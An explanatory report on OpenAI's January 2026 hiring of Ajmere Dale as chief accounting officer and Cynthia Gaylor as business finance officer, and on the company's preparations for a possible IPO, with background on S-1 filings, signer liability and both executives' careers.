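# OpenAI's hiring of Ajmere Dale and Cynthia Gaylor in January 2026 and its preparations for an IPO

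## What did OpenAI announce in January 2026, and who linked it to an IPO?

In January 2026 OpenAI appointed two senior finance executives. Ajmere Dale became chief accounting officer, and Cynthia Gaylor became business finance officer for corporate finance, a post that includes investor relations. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, announced both appointments on LinkedIn on January 27. Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering in the fourth quarter, and mentioned the two hires in the same passage. OpenAI submitted draft paperwork in June but had not gone public by early December, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported a new target of the first half of 2027.

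An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Before an IPO, a company's owners are mostly its founders, staff and private investors, and in the United States it generally doesn't have to publish its accounts. To list, it must file a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that reviews its disclosures. The S-1 contains audited accounts and a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to potential buyers. A company may first submit a confidential draft for the SEC to review before the public sees it.

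The CFO is responsible for all of a company's finances. A chief accounting officer, who usually works under the CFO, runs the accounting and produces the financial statements. "Business finance officer" is OpenAI's title for senior executives who each run one area of finance under the CFO. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI digs in on a fundamental disconnect in new research* that Gaylor's area covers corporate finance, long-range planning, capital strategy, "special situations" (usually one-off transactions) and investor relations. Investor relations means explaining a company's results and plans to shareholders and analysts.

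### OpenAI's position in January 2026

Press reports that month gave OpenAI's valuation as about $500 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed raising tens of billions at about $750 billion valuation* (2025), the figure came from a deal in October 2025 in which current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. The valuation was therefore based on what private buyers paid for a little over 1% of the company.

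OpenAI was already seeking more than $100 billion from investors at a higher valuation of $830 billion, with SoftBank considering about $30 billion and Amazon negotiating a stake of up to $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. The company had raised about $64 billion in its history to that point, according to Nolan (2026) in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*. Nolan thought an IPO would probably be in addition to the private round.

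OpenAI needed capital to pay for computing. Nolan cited reported commitments of $1.4 trillion in data center spending by 2033, and OpenAI had said it did not expect a profit until 2030. The bank HSBC projected that by 2030 the company would be $207 billion short of what it needed, even with revenue of as much as $213 billion.

It was hard for outsiders to tell how much OpenAI was earning. On January 18, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) gave revenue of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. These are annualized figures, which take the rate at which money is coming in at one point and project it over twelve months. When sales are tripling every year, the annualized figure at the end of a year is far higher than the revenue for that year. Some coverage omitted this distinction, and Estrada gave the $20 billion as revenue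 for 2025.

OpenAI's actual revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, a figure that became public only in June 2026, when the blogger Ed Zitron obtained audited accounts, which the Financial Times also verified. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, up from $8.78 billion the year before. The operating loss is a better guide to what the business cost to run than the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which was about $38.5 billion but reflects a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants. Zitron connects that charge with the company's change of legal structure. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was wary of leaked numbers but thought they showed only what observers already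 knew to be "directionally true."

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The reorganization on October 28, 2025 turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation still has control because it appoints every member of the company's board and can replace any of them at any time.

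The reorganization was useful for a possible listing because every owner now held the same ordinary kind of stock. Board chair Bret Taylor did not mention an IPO when he announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He wrote about the nonprofit's continuing control and described its stake, then worth about $130 billion, as a source of money for philanthropy.

### The finance team they joined

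Friar had been CFO since June 2024. She was previously chief executive of the neighborhood social network Nextdoor and, before that, CFO of the payments company Square (OpenAI, 2024). She recruited Dale from Square, which had since renamed itself Block. According to an April 2026 report in The Information, summarized in Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO*, she had not reported to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, since August 2025, which is unusual for a finance chief.

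Mike Liberatore joined OpenAI as business finance officer on September 16, 2025, before Gaylor was given the same title. He was hired to work on AI infrastructure, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires xAI's Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk's Firm* (2025) described the job as overseeing billions of dollars of spending. An OpenAI spokesperson told CFO Dive that Liberatore would report to Friar and support the team responsible for "scaling OpenAI's access to compute," the computing power used to train and run its models.

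Liberatore had spent nine years at Airbnb and then about four months as finance chief of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he helped lead large debt and equity raises. That experience was useful to OpenAI, which had just signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. This came to roughly $60 billion a year, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was around $10 billion. So four months before Gaylor's appointment, OpenAI had already put a senior finance executive in charge of its largest cost. Gaylor's job was to plan for the capital and deal with the people who supplied it.

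### From "not on the cards" to "a question of when"

On October 29, 2025, well before the hires, Reuters reported that OpenAI was considering filing for an IPO as soon as the second half of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. A spokesperson replied that a listing was "not our focus" and that the company therefore had no date for one, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI May Target $1 Trillion Valuation in IPO, Reuters Says* (2025). A week later, Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference, "We're not getting ready for an IPO," and said a listing was "not on the cards right now," SFist (2025) reported.

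Altman sounded less opposed to a listing than to running a public company himself. "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%," he said on a podcast on December 18. *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he liked the idea of public investors sharing in OpenAI's growth. He also said the company needed a lot of capital and would at some point exceed the limits on how many shareholders a private company can have. He said he did not know whether the IPO would come in 2026.

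By the following month Friar had changed her tone. In the week before she announced the hires, she told Maria Bartiromo of Fox, "An IPO isn't off the table; it's a question of when," as Estrada (2026) reported in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*. No OpenAI executive came closer to discussing a listing around the time of the appointments. Friar's remark concerned the company's general intentions, and Estrada's account of the interview includes nothing about recruitment.

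### The week of the announcement

The first public sign of the hires came on Friday, January 23, when Dale's employer, Block, disclosed that he had resigned "to pursue another opportunity," effective late February. Block made the disclosure in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed companies file with the SEC after certain important events, and did not name OpenAI. It had to report the departure because Dale was its principal accounting officer, the legal title for the person responsible for a company's accounting in its SEC filings. OpenAI was still private, so it did not have to report hiring him.

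Friar's post followed on Tuesday, January 27. The date comes from Estrada, who wrote in Fortune's newsletter for finance chiefs on Wednesday that Friar had announced the hires "yesterday." (Friar's LinkedIn post on Monday was a separate one about the World Economic Forum in Davos.) Friar presented the appointments as strengthening the finance leadership of a growing company. "The finance organization is rolling right now," she wrote, and described a company "operating at immense scale" with "rigor, pace, and a strong sense of ownership." Estrada mentioned Friar's television remark about an IPO just before the news of the hires but did not connect the two.

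On Thursday, January 29, the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was "laying the groundwork" for a fourth-quarter listing and had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks. This was faster than the timetable Reuters reported in October, when Friar was looking at a filing in late 2026 and a listing in 2027. According to the Journal, OpenAI was hurrying because the IPO market was reopening after a slow period and because its executives had privately worried that Anthropic, the rival AI developer that makes Claude, would list first. Anthropic had told its financial partners that it was open to a listing by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*, PYMNTS's detailed summary of the Journal's article.

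The order of listing mattered because few listed companies made most of their money from AI. According to Digital Today's account of the Journal's reasoning, the first developer to list was more likely to win over the many investors, including members of the public, who wanted to own shares in one. Anthropic could also make an easier case about profit, because it expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

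The Journal cautioned that a listing by the end of the year would be difficult for a fast-growing company facing heavy competition in its main consumer business, notably from Google. OpenAI also faced a trial in a lawsuit by its co-founder Musk, who was seeking up to $134 billion in damages. The reported "informal talks" were also an early step, which a company can take without having chosen its banks or drafted an S-1.

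### Who tied the hires to the listing

The press linked the two appointments to an IPO. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market* reproduces the opening of the Journal's report, apparently in close to its original wording. The report cites unnamed sources for the fourth-quarter plan and the talks with banks. The sentence about the talks ends by saying that OpenAI "is growing its finance team," and Dale and Gaylor are then named as examples. This order suggests that the hires were part of the preparations, but the passage cites no one as saying that OpenAI recruited either of them for that purpose.

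A day later, Nolan, summarizing the Journal's article for Fortune, wrote that OpenAI had hired new finance executives "to prepare for the listing." This is a stronger claim than the one in the opening of the Journal's article, though it may well reflect what the Journal's reporters believed. It rests on the same anonymous sources. OpenAI's representatives did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

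OpenAI itself does not appear ever to have linked the hires to an IPO. Friar's published remarks about them concern the scale of the business. When the company announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, it said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while," according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). It said it filed to keep its options open.

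This silence is weak evidence that the hires had nothing to do with a listing. US securities law restricts what a company may say to promote an offering before it files for one, and an executive who had just called an IPO "a question of when" had little reason to say more. Gaylor's responsibility for investor relations is consistent with plans for an IPO, but it is almost as consistent with OpenAI's effort that month to raise $100 billion privately.

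## Who is Ajmere Dale, and what does a chief accounting officer do before a listing?

Ajmere Dale is a British-trained accountant who spent about 13 years running the accounts of listed companies before joining OpenAI. He has been through one IPO, in 2012, as corporate controller (the manager in charge of day-to-day accounting) of the solar company SolarCity. He later worked under Friar at Square, but joined nine months after it listed.

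### SolarCity and its IPO

Dale has a master's degree in electrical and electronic engineering from Imperial College London and is a chartered accountant, according to Square (2016). He was SolarCity's controller from February 2009 to July 2016, so he was responsible for its financial reporting when it went public.

SolarCity sent the SEC a confidential draft of its IPO filing in April 2012 and five more drafts by mid-September. Its public filing, *Form S-1* (2012), followed on October 5. The company planned to sell shares at $13 to $15 each but cut the price to $8 after investors resisted. It raised $92 million in December, and the shares rose 47% on their first day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SolarCity soars on first day of trading* (2012).

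Robert Kelly, SolarCity's CFO, signed its S-1 as both principal financial officer and principal accounting officer. Dale did not sign it. SolarCity was also far smaller than OpenAI, with 2011 revenue of about $60 million, less than half a percent of OpenAI's in 2025.

The half-year figures in that S-1 contained a serious mistake, which Judge Smith (2018), in *Webb v. SolarCity*, later described in detail. SolarCity both sold solar systems and leased them. It charged the costs of a sale against revenue at once, but spread the overhead costs of a lease over the lease's term, typically 20 years. It therefore had to divide its overhead between the two businesses, and used a ratio to do so:

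overhead ratio = overhead costs ÷ (earlier period's direct costs + current period's direct costs)

From the first quarter of 2012, SolarCity left the earlier period's direct costs out of the ratio's denominator. In Smith's example, overhead of $10 million and direct costs of $20 million give a ratio of 50%. Leaving out $5 million of direct costs from the earlier period raises the ratio to 67%, and the leasing business takes on a third more overhead than it should. This moved costs that belonged to sales into leases, where they would reduce profit only gradually.

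The error lasted seven quarters, until senior managers noticed odd sales margins while reviewing the 2013 accounts. SolarCity had reported a gross margin of 21% on its 2012 sales of solar systems. The correction lowered that margin to minus 5% and raised the company's net loss for the year from $91.6 million to $113.7 million.

A shareholder sued SolarCity, its chief executive and Kelly for fraud, but did not sue Dale. Dale appears in the opinion because unnamed former employees said that the six or seven cost accountants reported to him and that he had discussed the allocation of overhead with the chief executive. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. On the facts alleged, Smith found an honest mistake by a "mismanaged organization" more plausible than fraud, and noted that the accounting department and the outside auditors had apparently missed the error too.

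The opinion does not identify who made the mistake, but it occurred in accounts Dale was responsible for, during the year of the IPO. His experience of going public therefore includes a correction that wiped out a reported profit margin. Square hired him two years after the correction.

### Ten years at Square and Block

Block, then called Square, appointed Dale chief accounting officer on August 29, 2016, when he was 46. The company had listed in November 2015 and later credited Friar with steering it through the IPO. She was covering the chief accounting officer's duties as well as her own until Dale took over. They worked together until she left in December 2018, and he stayed for another seven years.

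Friar therefore knew that Dale could run the accounts of a company that had recently gone public. OpenAI would need that skill at least as much after a listing as before one. Dale would also have been a sensible choice for a fast-growing company that planned to stay private.

Dale's resignation from Block took effect on February 26, 2026. Block's notice listed January 21 as the date of the earliest event reported, so he probably resigned two days before the company made the news public. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, served as interim principal accounting officer while the company looked for a successor.

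On April 30 Block appointed Andrea Acosta, previously chief accounting officer of Pinterest, and she started on May 26. She receives a salary of $550,000, a signing bonus of $250,000 and $8 million in stock that vests over four years, or about $2.55 million a year before the signing bonus. When Dale took the same job in 2016, he received a salary of $245,000, a signing bonus of $100,000 and 130,000 shares over five years. Acosta's terms are a guide to what a large listed technology company now pays for the role, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays Dale.

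These dates also give a rough idea of how long such a hire takes. Block took a little over three months to name Acosta, and Dale's offer letter from Square came almost three months before he started there. If OpenAI took as long, it was already recruiting in the autumn of 2025, around the time Friar said a listing was not on the cards. This is only an inference, and OpenAI may not have needed a search because Friar already knew Dale.

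OpenAI does not appear to have published Dale's start date, and Estrada wrote in January only that Dale "is joining." If he started after leaving Block, he had been in the job for at most 15 weeks when OpenAI announced its confidential submission on June 8. The 2025 financial year ended before he arrived, so other people had kept that year's books, though he may have overseen the last part of the audit. He does not seem to have spoken publicly about OpenAI's accounts since he joined, which is normal for an accounting chief at a company preparing an offering.

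### The work before a listing

The job begins with closing the books. At the end of each month and quarter, accountants record every sale, cost and debt from that period, check the records against bank statements and contracts, and combine the accounts of all the subsidiaries. A private company can be slow to close if its investors and lenders are patient. A newly listed company generally has to file a report within 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. One former SolarCity employee said the company's close was "never on time" before the IPO.

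OpenAI uses its own tool, ChatGPT Work, to combine data from several systems into one dashboard for the monthly close, Fortune (2026) reported in August from a presentation on the company's finance team. The tool does not replace the underlying accounting system, and a controller still has to sign off. Fortune noted that the presenters spent little time on how anyone would audit the decisions of AI agents. Outside auditors would want to know, because they have to be able to trace a figure to the evidence for it.

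The right accounting treatment isn't obvious for many transactions, so the chief accounting officer must decide how to treat them. For example, a contract may combine several services, and the company has to decide how much revenue belongs to each and when to count it. The accounting staff usually write a memo setting out the facts, the relevant rule and the reasons for the choice, which the company can show the auditor or the SEC if either questions the treatment years later. People also have to keep following a sound policy. SolarCity applied its overhead formula correctly in 2010 and 2011 but got it wrong in 2012.

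The outside auditor tests the records and gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are fair. It has to be independent, so it can't prepare the accounts or choose the accounting treatments. The chief accounting officer's staff supply the evidence, defend their judgments and correct any errors the auditor finds. A company can't rely on the auditor to catch everything, because SolarCity's auditor did not catch the mistake in the 2012 accounts.

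The accounting team then prepares the financial statements for the S-1. SolarCity's S-1 contained audited income statements for three years, audited balance sheets for two, and unaudited figures for the most recent half-year. The notes to the statements explain the company's accounting policies, debts and commitments. The team must also check that the financial figures in the rest of the prospectus, including the description of the business, agree with the accounts.

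The SEC's staff read the draft and reply with written comments, many of them about accounting. In September 2013, SolarCity was preparing to sell more securities. It had promised to compensate investors in its solar funds if the government reduced certain tax credits or grants, and the SEC asked, in a comment on one footnote, for the maximum the company might have to pay. SolarCity (2013) argued through its lawyers a week later that it could not reliably estimate a maximum, because it could not predict how the authorities would value its systems, and it offered a rewritten paragraph for future filings. A first S-1 can go through several rounds of comments, and SolarCity's six confidential drafts suggest that its own did.

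A company can do all this without a chief accounting officer, as long as someone takes legal responsibility. Kelly took it as CFO of SolarCity, and Ahuja took it for three months at Block. OpenAI could probably have filed with Friar in both roles, so Dale's appointment was not a legal condition of an IPO. But a CFO who was also raising more than $100 billion would have struggled to supervise every accounting decision herself.

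### Who signs, and who can be sued

Section 6(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 (15 U.S.C. § 77f) requires the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the "comptroller or principal accounting officer," and a majority of the board to sign an S-1. If OpenAI designates Dale as its principal accounting officer, as Block did, he will have to sign.

Section 11 of the same act (15 U.S.C. § 77k) lets people who buy the shares sue every signer if the S-1 misstated or left out a material fact when it took effect. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. The buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense, but an individual signer can escape liability by showing due diligence.

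To establish due diligence for most of the S-1, signers must show that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the contents were true. The standard is lower for the audited accounts, where signers may rely on the auditor as an expert. They must show only that they did not believe the figures were false and had no reasonable grounds to believe so.

The lighter test helps an accounting chief less than an ordinary director, because the accounting chief knows the company's accounts. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected the defense of the controller of a bowling alley builder. He had done the work his superiors asked for and assumed others would make sure the rest was accurate. The judge held that once he had signed, he could not leave ensuring its accuracy to others.

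The SolarCity case was easier for the defendants because the shareholder sued under a different law, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires proof of intent or deliberate recklessness. An honest mistake would not have protected the company under Section 11. But IPO buyers would probably have recovered nothing under Section 11, which measures their loss from the price they paid, up to the offering price. They had paid $8 for shares still worth about $61 when the suit began. Signers face the most danger when a company lists at a high price and its shares then fall.

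Companies usually buy insurance for their officers and promise to cover their legal costs. SolarCity made such promises to its executives, but it also disclosed in its S-1 that the SEC considers a promise to cover liabilities under the Securities Act to be against public policy and unenforceable. An accounting chief who signs an S-1 therefore has a personal reason to resist filing before the accounts are ready.

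OpenAI's confidential submission in June did not expose Dale to this liability. A confidential draft needs no signatures, and Section 11 applies only once a registration statement takes effect. If he signs the final version, he will be answerable for the whole document, including accounts for years before he joined OpenAI.

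## Who is Cynthia Gaylor, and what was her part in Twitter's 2013 IPO?

Cynthia Gaylor is a former technology banker who has been CFO of two listed software companies, Pivotal Software and DocuSign. She led Pivotal's IPO in 2018, a more senior role in a listing than Dale had as SolarCity's controller. She was also at Twitter when it went public in November 2013, but her job there was to buy other companies, and there appears to be no first-hand account of her working on the IPO.

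### From Morgan Stanley to Twitter

Gaylor has an economics degree from the Wharton School and began her career on a trading floor in New York. She then spent 18 years as an investment banker for technology companies, according to *DocuSign's CFO sees 'green field opportunity'* (Estrada, 2021). She worked at Morgan Stanley from March 2006 to May 2013 and became a managing director in its technology group.

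A bank that manages an IPO helps the company write its prospectus, finds buyers for the shares and advises on the price. Gaylor led the Morgan Stanley team that carried out such deals for technology companies. McGee's *Twitter Hires New Corporate Development Chief With IPO Background* quoted her LinkedIn profile, which at the time mentioned work on IPOs, later share sales, private placements and debt. Her clients included LinkedIn, Netflix, Workday and Facebook, whose 2012 IPO she worked on.

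Twitter announced on May 2, 2013 that it had hired Gaylor as head of corporate development, the function that finds and buys other companies. Much of the press took this as a step toward an IPO. The Next Web's *Twitter hires Cynthia Gaylor of Morgan Stanley to run its corporate development* (2013) described the hire as "on road to IPO." Gaylor described the job differently in her first tweet, writing that she looked forward to "focusing on M&A [mergers and acquisitions] + strategy." The Register's *Twitter snaps up ex-banker IPO expert* (2013) reproduced the tweet.

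Her description fits what unnamed sources told Primack (2013) a few days later for *Twitter banker hire isn't about IPO*. They said Twitter had started recruiting for the post the previous summer and had first looked for people who already ran corporate development elsewhere. A company that wanted someone to manage its listing would more likely have started with bankers. Google had done something like that when it hired the banker Lise Buyer a year before its IPO. Primack concluded that Gaylor's hiring was weak evidence about Twitter's plans to list.

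Twitter did go public six months later, so the reporters who expected an IPO were right. But if Primack's sources were correct, Gaylor's appointment was poor evidence that one was coming.

### Her part in the Twitter IPO

Gaylor started at Twitter in June 2013, about five months before its shares began trading. The company announced in September that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, published its S-1 on October 3, and began trading on November 7. The shares rose that day, valuing the company at $23 billion (Dash, 2013, *What I Learned From Twitter's Leaders*).

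Twitter's CFO was Mike Gupta, who had joined in November 2012. He had previously run investor relations, treasury and corporate finance at the games company Zynga, according to Twitter's leadership page. Ali Rowghani, the chief operating officer, had been CFO before him. According to Fox Business' *Factbox*, Rowghani had influence over acquisitions and which outside investors could own Twitter's shares. So Twitter already had two executives whose work resembled Gaylor's present job at OpenAI.

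The closest thing to a first-hand account is an interview Gaylor gave while she was CFO of DocuSign, in Docusign's *What Does it Take to be a Modern CFO?* She recalled that at Morgan Stanley she had just taken Facebook public and "we" (the bank) "were about to take Twitter public" when a former colleague suggested she apply for the Twitter job. Twitter ultimately gave the main role in its IPO to Goldman Sachs instead of Morgan Stanley, Fortune (2014) reported.

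Gaylor talked about doubling the business while she was at Twitter, entering new markets and buying more than a dozen companies in a short period. Her team then had to integrate those companies into Twitter. She did not mention the IPO.

Gaylor may still have helped with the IPO. A company that is buying others while it prepares to list may have to describe the larger purchases in its prospectus, and her department would have known the details. Colleagues would also have had good reason to ask her for advice, since she had just worked on Facebook's listing as a banker. But this is a guess. Gaylor was a senior employee of Twitter during its IPO, but the evidence doesn't show that she helped take the company public.

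### Pivotal's IPO

Gaylor left Twitter in October 2014 and advised executives and boards independently until May 2016, when she became CFO of Pivotal. These dates come from Pivotal's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement. Pivotal sold a platform on which large companies built and ran their software, and consulting to teach them to use it. Dell Technologies owned most of Pivotal.

Pivotal submitted a confidential draft S-1 on December 15, 2017, 19 months after Gaylor arrived. It filed publicly on March 23, 2018, priced its shares at $15 on April 19 and began trading in New York the next day. The shares opened at $16.75 and closed at about $15.72, and the IPO valued the company at $3.9 billion, according to CRN's *Pivotal CFO*. Technology stocks were falling that day, and Rob Mee, Pivotal's chief executive, told Fortune (2018) that his CFO had just called it "sort of a tough day to go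 public."

The offering totaled 42.55 million shares, worth about $638 million at the IPO price. Pivotal issued 38.7 million of them, and an existing shareholder sold the rest, according to Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the company. Pivotal therefore raised about $580 million before fees.

Her responsibility for this IPO is much clearer than for Twitter's. As CFO, she had to sign the S-1 and accept the liability that came with it. She spoke for the company on its first day of trading. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian fund she later advised, credits her with "leading the company's IPO" in its biography of her and does not mention Twitter.

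At Pivotal, Gaylor had to sell investors shares that gave them almost no say in running the company. After the IPO, Dell held about 70% of Pivotal's shares but 96% of the votes, because its shares carried ten votes each. People who buy OpenAI's shares would also have little say if the OpenAI Foundation keeps its power to appoint the whole board.

Pivotal was far smaller than OpenAI, though. Its annual revenue was a little over $500 million when it listed, about 4% of OpenAI's in 2025. Pivotal's losses were also shrinking, from $282.7 million in its 2016 financial year to $232.9 million in the next, while OpenAI's operating loss more than doubled in 2025.

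Pivotal was a listed company for 20 months. Dell Technologies (2020) disclosed that VMware, another company it controlled, completed its purchase of Pivotal on December 30, 2019. Some sources say Gaylor left in July 2019. But SEC (2019) records include a share transaction report in her name for the day the sale closed, and InsiderTrades' *Cynthia Gaylor Biography and Net Worth* gives December as her last month.

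### DocuSign and her record with public investors

In December 2018, while still at Pivotal, Gaylor joined the board of DocuSign, which makes electronic signature software. She chaired the board's audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. DocuSign had gone public in spring 2018, before she arrived, and she had no part in its IPO. Some coverage of her move to OpenAI dated the IPO to 2017, but DocuSign had only just filed for it when Pivotal listed in April 2018.

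She became DocuSign's CFO in September 2020. In the company's announcement, carried in AIwire's *DocuSign Promotes Michael Sheridan to Lead International* (2020), chief executive Dan Springer called her "the ideal successor." Her department's responsibilities included accounting, tax, treasury, internal audit and investor relations. Her job at OpenAI is narrower and does not include accounting.

Listed companies often publish a forecast with their results, and investors sell when it disappoints them. Gaylor was CFO of Pivotal when its shares fell sharply after a forecast in June 2019, 14 months after its IPO, and CFO of DocuSign when the same thing happened there in December 2021.

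DocuSign's case shows how hard it is to forecast a business whose growth is slowing. The pandemic had forced people to sign documents online, and revenue in the quarter the company reported in June 2021 was 58% higher than a year earlier. By March 2023, growth was down to 19%. A CFO has little control over demand, but she has a large say in how cautiously the company forecasts it. OpenAI would have the same difficulty if it listed, because nobody knows when its rapid growth will slow.

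DocuSign announced on March 9, 2023 that Gaylor would step down. Its shares fell nearly 14% before the market opened the next day, and some analysts were worried about the change of CFO, according to CFO Dive. But the company had also just published its results, and Gaylor had told analysts that the economy had "gotten a little bit worse," so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to her departure. DocuSign said she was not leaving over any disagreement about its accounts or disclosures.

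She stayed on while the company looked for a replacement. In May, DocuSign (2023) named Blake Grayson, the CFO of the advertising company The Trade Desk, as her successor, and Gaylor left in June after the first-quarter results.

Her only publicly known post between then and January 2026 appears to be senior adviser at Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The fund's biography of her gives no dates and does not name the unit she advised. Senior advisers in its venture capital arm help the companies it invests in with strategy and operations, and may join their boards, according to the fund's *Our strategy*. If her role was similar, she spent part of this period helping companies on behalf of an investor. When OpenAI hired her, she had not run a company's finances for two and a half years.

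### Choosing what to measure

OpenAI put Gaylor in charge of corporate finance, long-range planning, capital strategy and investor relations. It does not appear to have published a more detailed job description.

Part of it is deciding which figures to show investors. Accounting rules dictate much of what goes into the financial statements, but a company can add its own measures, which investors will then expect every quarter. If it later drops one, it usually has to explain why.

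Pivotal's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017), a confidential draft prepared while Gaylor was CFO, puts subscription revenue ahead of total revenue in its opening summary. Subscription revenue grew 58% in the 2017 financial year, to $150 million, while total revenue grew 48%, to $416.3 million. Most of Pivotal's revenue still came from consulting, but investors tend to pay more for subscription businesses because customers keep renewing.

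At DocuSign, Gaylor watched the net retention rate. The usual calculation takes the customers a company had a year ago and compares what they pay now with what they paid then:

net retention rate = what those customers pay now ÷ what they paid a year ago

The rate leaves out new customers and counts those who have left as paying nothing, so it measures growth among existing customers only. DocuSign's rate was 125% in the quarter it reported in June 2021, which means a group of customers who had paid $100 million a year earlier would be paying $125 million.

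OpenAI faces a similarly awkward choice about whether to include annualized revenue in its S-1. The filing would have to contain audited revenue, which for 2025 was far below the annualized figure Friar published. If OpenAI also presented annualized revenue, someone would have to define exactly how the company calculates it and then stick to the definition.

### Forecasts and capital

Long-range planning means building a financial model of the company for several years ahead. OpenAI's model has to estimate how many people will pay for its products, how much computing power they will use and what that power will cost. OpenAI signs contracts for computing power years before using it, so it would need such a model even if it never went public. Private investors and lenders also ask to see one.

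A company can show its forecasts to private investors under a confidentiality agreement, but IPO prospectuses rarely contain them. The federal law that protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts does not cover IPOs, so a wrong prediction in a prospectus is legally risky. Instead, managers usually explain their plans to research analysts at the banks, who make their own forecasts and discuss them with investors. Gaylor's staff would probably prepare the sessions with analysts, and the market would first judge OpenAI by the forecasts that came out of them.

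Capital strategy means deciding how much money to raise, when, and in what form. A company that borrows has to pay interest and repay the debt, but its owners keep their shares. A company that sells new shares has nothing to repay, but its existing owners end up with a smaller part of it. The size of that loss depends on the valuation:

new investors' stake = money raised ÷ (valuation before the deal + money raised)

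If OpenAI raised $100 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, the new investors would own 16.7% of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would shrink from 26% to about 21.7%, assuming it bought no shares and had no special protection. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the same investment would buy 9.1%, and the Foundation would keep about 23.6%. A company that expects its value to rise therefore has a reason to delay raising money, though it may not be able to if it is running short of cash.

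A planned IPO adds decisions, such as how many of the shares on offer should be new and how many should come from existing owners. At Pivotal, about nine in ten were new. But OpenAI needed a capital strategy even without an IPO. It raised $110 billion privately in February 2026, within weeks of announcing her appointment, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* reported.

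### Meeting investors before a listing

OpenAI needed investor relations even as a private company, because its investors expect regular news. In a discussion OpenAI hosted on its forum, Friar described how the finance team uses custom versions of ChatGPT for this work.

The work changes when a company goes public. A private company can tell one large investor more than another. Once it is public, an SEC rule called Regulation FD generally forbids it to give important information to selected investors or analysts before everyone else. The company therefore needs set channels where investors know to look for its news. Before its IPO, Twitter told the SEC that it planned to release information through three Twitter accounts, including chief executive Dick Costolo's, IR Magazine reported.

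A company preparing an IPO may also sound out large investors before offering them shares. Since 2019, the SEC's Rule 163B has let any company hold such meetings, whether or not it has filed an S-1. Only institutions such as pension funds and asset managers can take part. They can say whether they would be interested and what worries them about the business, and the company can change its presentation or timing in response. The company does not have to publish what it tells these investors, but they can sue if it misleads them.

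These meetings could be especially useful for OpenAI because few investors have ever had to value a company with such large revenue and losses, and the number willing to buy would help determine how much it could raise. The meetings require similar skills to a private funding round and would involve many of the same institutions.

The limits on publicity are stricter. A company may not offer shares to the general public before it files an S-1, and the SEC counts interviews or advertisements that stir up interest in the shares as offers. The company can still make its ordinary product announcements and publish a short notice that it plans an offering. On October 3, 2013, Twitter tweeted that its S-1 was about to become public and added that the tweet "does not constitute an offer of any securities for sale," according to PBS NewsHour's *#twitter* (2013).

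A confidential submission does not count as a filing for this purpose, so the draft OpenAI submitted in June 2026 did not allow its executives to promote the shares. After a public filing, they can talk to more investors, but most written promotion still has to go through the prospectus. Companies usually have lawyers check speeches and interviews throughout this period, and an investor relations chief has to make sure executives say the same thing to everyone.

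Gaylor does not appear to have made any public statement for OpenAI since joining. She may well be meeting investors in private, where most of her work before a listing would happen.

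## What accounting and control work must OpenAI finish before it can list?

To list, OpenAI needs three years of audited results, two audited balance sheets, and an auditor that meets the standards for public companies. It does not have to prove beforehand that its internal controls work. Under the rules as they stood in the autumn of 2026, a company that listed in May 2027 would not have to report on its controls until early 2029.

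Preparing the accounts is the harder part because OpenAI must judge how to record its dealings with Microsoft, its computing suppliers, its employees and its early investors. Those judgments could change its reported revenue, debts or losses by billions of dollars.

### The accounts in the S-1

OpenAI's S-1 must include audited balance sheets for its last two year-ends, and audited statements of income, cash flow and changes in shareholders' equity for its last three years. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) explains these requirements. An "emerging growth company" needs only two years of audited results, but OpenAI doesn't qualify because its 2025 revenue was more than ten times the limit of $1.235 billion in the latest financial year.

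When a company's first S-1 takes effect, its newest balance sheet also generally can't be more than 134 days old. A company whose financial year ends on December 31 can use its September figures until mid-February, but after that it needs audited accounts for the year just ended.

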